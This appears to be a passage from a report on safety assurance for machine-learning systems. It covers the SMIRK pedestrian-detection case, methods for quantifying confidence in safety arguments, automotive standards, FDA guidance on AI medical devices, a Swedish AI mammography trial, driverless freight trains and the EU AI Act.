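The detector alone made too many false detections. The autoencoder fixed this but made the system miss about 18 times as many nearby pedestrians. The written requirement allows repeated misses in 1% of sequences, but the team compared the results with a limit of 3%, and the complete system meets only the 3% limit.

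More seriously, the published breakdown by figure shows that the autoencoder caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres, and that 2,546 of them were of the construction worker. If he appeared in a third of the nearby pedestrian images, as he did in the whole set, the system missed him in about 9% of them, above the 7% limit. The autoencoder probably treated his work clothes as unusual because nobody in the training images wore such clothes. Borg and colleagues report that the system met every requirement, including one to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance.

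SMIRK's safety argument relied mainly on test results and the autoencoder. The checks on the data mainly confirmed that the simulator had produced what the team specified. The models do not explain their outputs, and AMLAS did not require them to. Hawkins and colleagues treat interpretability as a safety requirement only if developers can link it to a safety outcome.

The link between the hazards and the numerical limits is weak. The team adapted most of the limits from earlier research. They took a target of 93% accuracy from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked in simulation that it was suitable, but did not derive the target from an acceptable rate of injuries. They also warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and report that their industrial partners were very reluctant to be named in ways that might suggest liability.

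### Putting a number on confidence

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that in a large argument, small doubts about individual steps can add up to a significant one, even when every step is plausible. If a safety case needs 20 independent claims to be true and each is 95% likely, the chance that they are all true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Subjective logic is one way to calculate such totals. It describes confidence in a claim with three numbers that add up to 1. For r successes and s failures, they are

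belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) apply Subjective Logic to a detector that found 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106. These counts give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The researchers then add more uncertainty by hand to allow for limited knowledge of the dataset's quality, so nearly all of the final uncertainty comes from judgement rather than the counts.

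Their method also updates the numbers during use. Software examines ten frames at a time and counts a frame as a failure if the detector misses at least half the cones. Failures reduce belief at once, while successes raise it gradually. This worked in a simulator, where the software had access to the position of every cone. A real car would need another way to identify missed cones.

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to a whole safety case. Each step from evidence to a claim has its own belief value. If belief is 0.9 in the evidence and 0.95 in the step, belief in the claim is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. In the paper's example, three pieces of evidence with beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 led to a belief of 0.74 in the main claim, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of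 0.21. These values describe confidence in the argument, so the 0.26 of disbelief and uncertainty is not the probability of an accident.

The main objection is that people have to supply many of the inputs. Herd and colleagues chose 0.95 for every step in the example. In a chain of three steps with perfect evidence, 0.95 gives a final belief of 0.86 and 0.90 gives 0.73, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would show which input value is right. They acknowledge that assessors often have to rely on expert judgement, and that the calculation assumes independent evidence, which is often untrue when several measurements use the same dataset or model. For example, the aircraft detector's miss rate, calibration and warning rate might all come from the same test flights.

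Graydon and Holloway examined 12 earlier techniques for quantifying confidence and found cases where nine of them gave implausible results. At least two of the nine used the same three quantities as subjective logic. Only two of the 12 came with any empirical assessment, and most relied on a worked example that gave a plausible answer.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2026) present a method that they say avoids those counterexamples. It uses elementary results such as Fréchet bounds, which hold even if claims depend on each other. For example, if two claims are 95% and 90% likely, the chance that both are true is at least 85%. With 20 claims, the minimum is 80% if each claim is 99% likely, but 0% if each is 95% likely.

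Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using their method only in addition to checking an argument's logic and looking for objections. That seems the right role for all of these methods. A calculation can help reviewers find the weakest step, but the final figure is a poor basis for approving a system.

### What the car standards ask for

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that occur even though nothing has broken, such as a network failing to detect a pedestrian in low sun. Borg and colleagues, working from a draft of the standard, describe a process in which developers identify conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour and test the system in them. The developers then look for hazardous scenarios they did not know about and estimate how likely the remaining ones are. Gaps in the training data can cause such behaviour. Uncertainty estimates and explanations could help, but the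 standard does not prescribe a particular method.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is specifically about AI in road vehicles. It goes further on data, covering a dataset's requirements, collection, checking and maintenance. It also calls for an argument that the AI system is safe, and treats explainability as one of several properties that may matter for safety. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue before a full standard is ready.

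UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. Herd and Heinemann explain that the standard requires evidence for every claim and factual data to support that evidence. Developers also attach safety performance indicators to claims. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, such as the rate of low-confidence detections, and if the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds. Uncertainty estimates are therefore useful both before and after approval.

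None of the three documents sets a minimum number of images, a maximum calibration error or a pass mark for explanations. No regulator appears to require them for approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, which do not require any of the three. The European Union approves vehicles before sale, and under its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, authorities assess the manufacturer's safety concept and safety management system. A manufacturer could use the three documents to organise its evidence for that assessment, but following them does not guarantee approval.

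### How the FDA assesses medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, whereas no learned function appears to have been approved for a civil aircraft. Medical devices are easier to assess in one important respect, because many detect a disease common enough for the manufacturer to measure the error rate on a few hundred or a few thousand patients.

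In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on what a manufacturer should submit.

- **Data.** The manufacturer describes how it collected the data, how well they represent the intended patients, how experts established the right answers, and how it kept the test data separate.
- **Performance.** It reports results with confidence intervals, both overall and for subgroups such as sex, age and race. It should also check for differences between sites or types of equipment where these matter.
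- **Transparency.** It tells users what the device does, what inputs it needs, how well it performed and what its known limitations are. The draft includes an example of a model card, a short summary of this information.

The FDA issued this guidance as a draft, so manufacturers need to check whether a final version has replaced it. Even final guidance is not legally binding, but a manufacturer that takes a different approach has to justify it.

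Measuring a device's performance in a subgroup requires data from many patients in that subgroup. If a device detects cancer in 180 of 200 patients who have it, its detection rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 85% to 94%. If only 20 of those patients belong to a subgroup and the device detects cancer in 18 of them, the rate is still 90%, but the interval runs from 68% to 99%. The device could be considerably worse for that subgroup even though the measured rates are the same.

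The FDA can also authorise changes to a device in advance. Congress provided for this in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. For instance, a plan might allow retraining on images from a new scanner if the detection rate stays above 90%. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Because retrained networks with equal scores can behave differently, a good plan would repeat the subgroup tests as well as the overall test for every version.

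The FDA relies mainly on measured performance and does not generally require a manufacturer to show why a network gave a particular answer. This approach is reasonable for patients and equipment like those in the test, but it can leave shortcuts undetected. For example, the pneumonia network that could recognise hospitals would have passed a test at the hospitals that supplied its training data.

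### What a screening trial adds

A randomised trial in Sweden tested AI in routine breast cancer screening of about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* in *The Lancet*. For half of the women, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. For the others, software estimated the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the lower-risk images, and two read the highest-risk ones.

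| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI group had no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload.

A test on stored images can measure how often software recognises known cancers. The trial could also count cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, because the researchers followed the women after screening. It also measured how radiologists used the software's advice, including any tendency to trust it too much, which a heat map or a calibration test cannot measure.

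The trial was too small to show whether using AI affects the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The results also come from one screening programme and the software it used. They do not show which features the software relies on, so they are weaker evidence about a new scanner or a retrained version.

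Collisions are too rare to be the outcome measured in a similar trial of the aircraft detector. Researchers could instead give the display to half of a group of pilots and compare how early the two halves notice other aircraft. Unlike testing the network alone, this would show whether pilots with the display search the sky less carefully.

### Driverless freight trains

Driverless metros have run for decades, but on tracks that are closed to the public. A driverless freight train on an ordinary line has to detect people, vehicles and fallen trees. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) argues that such a train could be certified if it used machine learning only to detect obstacles. Conventional software would control speed and braking under existing railway standards, and the signalling system would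 still decide which track the train may use. The paper proposes a safety case under UL 4600 for obstacle detection.

The design by Peleska and colleagues has three detection units, each with two channels. The train proceeds normally only if all three units report that the track is clear. They calculate that this can keep the rate of hazardous failures below 10⁻⁷ per hour at speeds up to 120 km/h. They found no reliable failure figures for faster trains and consider high-speed passenger trains without staff impossible to certify at present.

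The calculation assumes that the units fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish this at such low failure rates. If fog hides 1 obstacle in 100,000 from all three cameras, the train will miss at least that share, however reliable each unit is otherwise. Peleska and colleagues suggest adding radar or another type of sensor, which would help with fog, but developers would still have to look for other shared causes of failure.

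Requiring agreement also causes unnecessary stops. If each unit wrongly reports an obstacle on 1% of journeys, at least one of the three will do so on about 3%. This is usually acceptable for a freight train because stopping is safe.

This is an analysis of a proposed design, not an approval. At the end of 2023, the team knew of prototypes but no driverless train fully approved for open track.

SAFEXPLAIN, an EU-funded project, applied similar ideas to railways, cars and spacecraft. *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, published by CORDIS, the EU's research information service, covers the project's work from October 2022 to March 2024. The team defined a development process for learned software and designs for different levels of risk. In these designs, the network might only provide additional information, intervene in managing safety, or perform the safety function itself.

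The team also developed checks that accompany each prediction and indicate whether the input differs from the training data, whether the model is reliable on familiar inputs, and whether the input contains enough information, which it may not when objects overlap. By March 2024 the railway example ran on the project's chosen processor. CORDIS reports that relevant organisations had assessed the development process positively, but gives no error rates and mentions no approval.

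### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including those used as safety components in some regulated products. Three of its articles closely match evidence about data, transparency and performance.

| Article | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 10 | Data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Providers must also look for harmful bias. |
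| 13 | Users must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's accuracy, limitations and known risks. |
| 15 | The system must be accurate, robust and secure enough throughout its life, and the instructions must state the accuracy measures. |

None of these articles requires calibrated confidence values, an out-of-distribution detector or heat maps. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe any features that help explain the output. A provider could therefore meet the requirement in different ways, including with a simpler model.

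The three articles apply only indirectly to aircraft, cars and trains, through the European Commission, which must take them into account when it makes rules under the laws for those industries. EASA's proposed rules are one result. The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies directly to medical devices that need an outside assessment. In December 2025 the Commission proposed treating medical devices more like aircraft and cars.

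The requirements for high-risk systems are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The delay gives standards bodies more time to write harmonised standards. Once the Commission has listed such a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The Commission requested these standards in 2023, but the European bodies CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 they opened a draft on quality management for public comment, while work on data and accuracy continued. A provider that must rely on drafts has to make its own case that its data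 are "sufficiently representative", since ISO/IEC 5259 sets no threshold.
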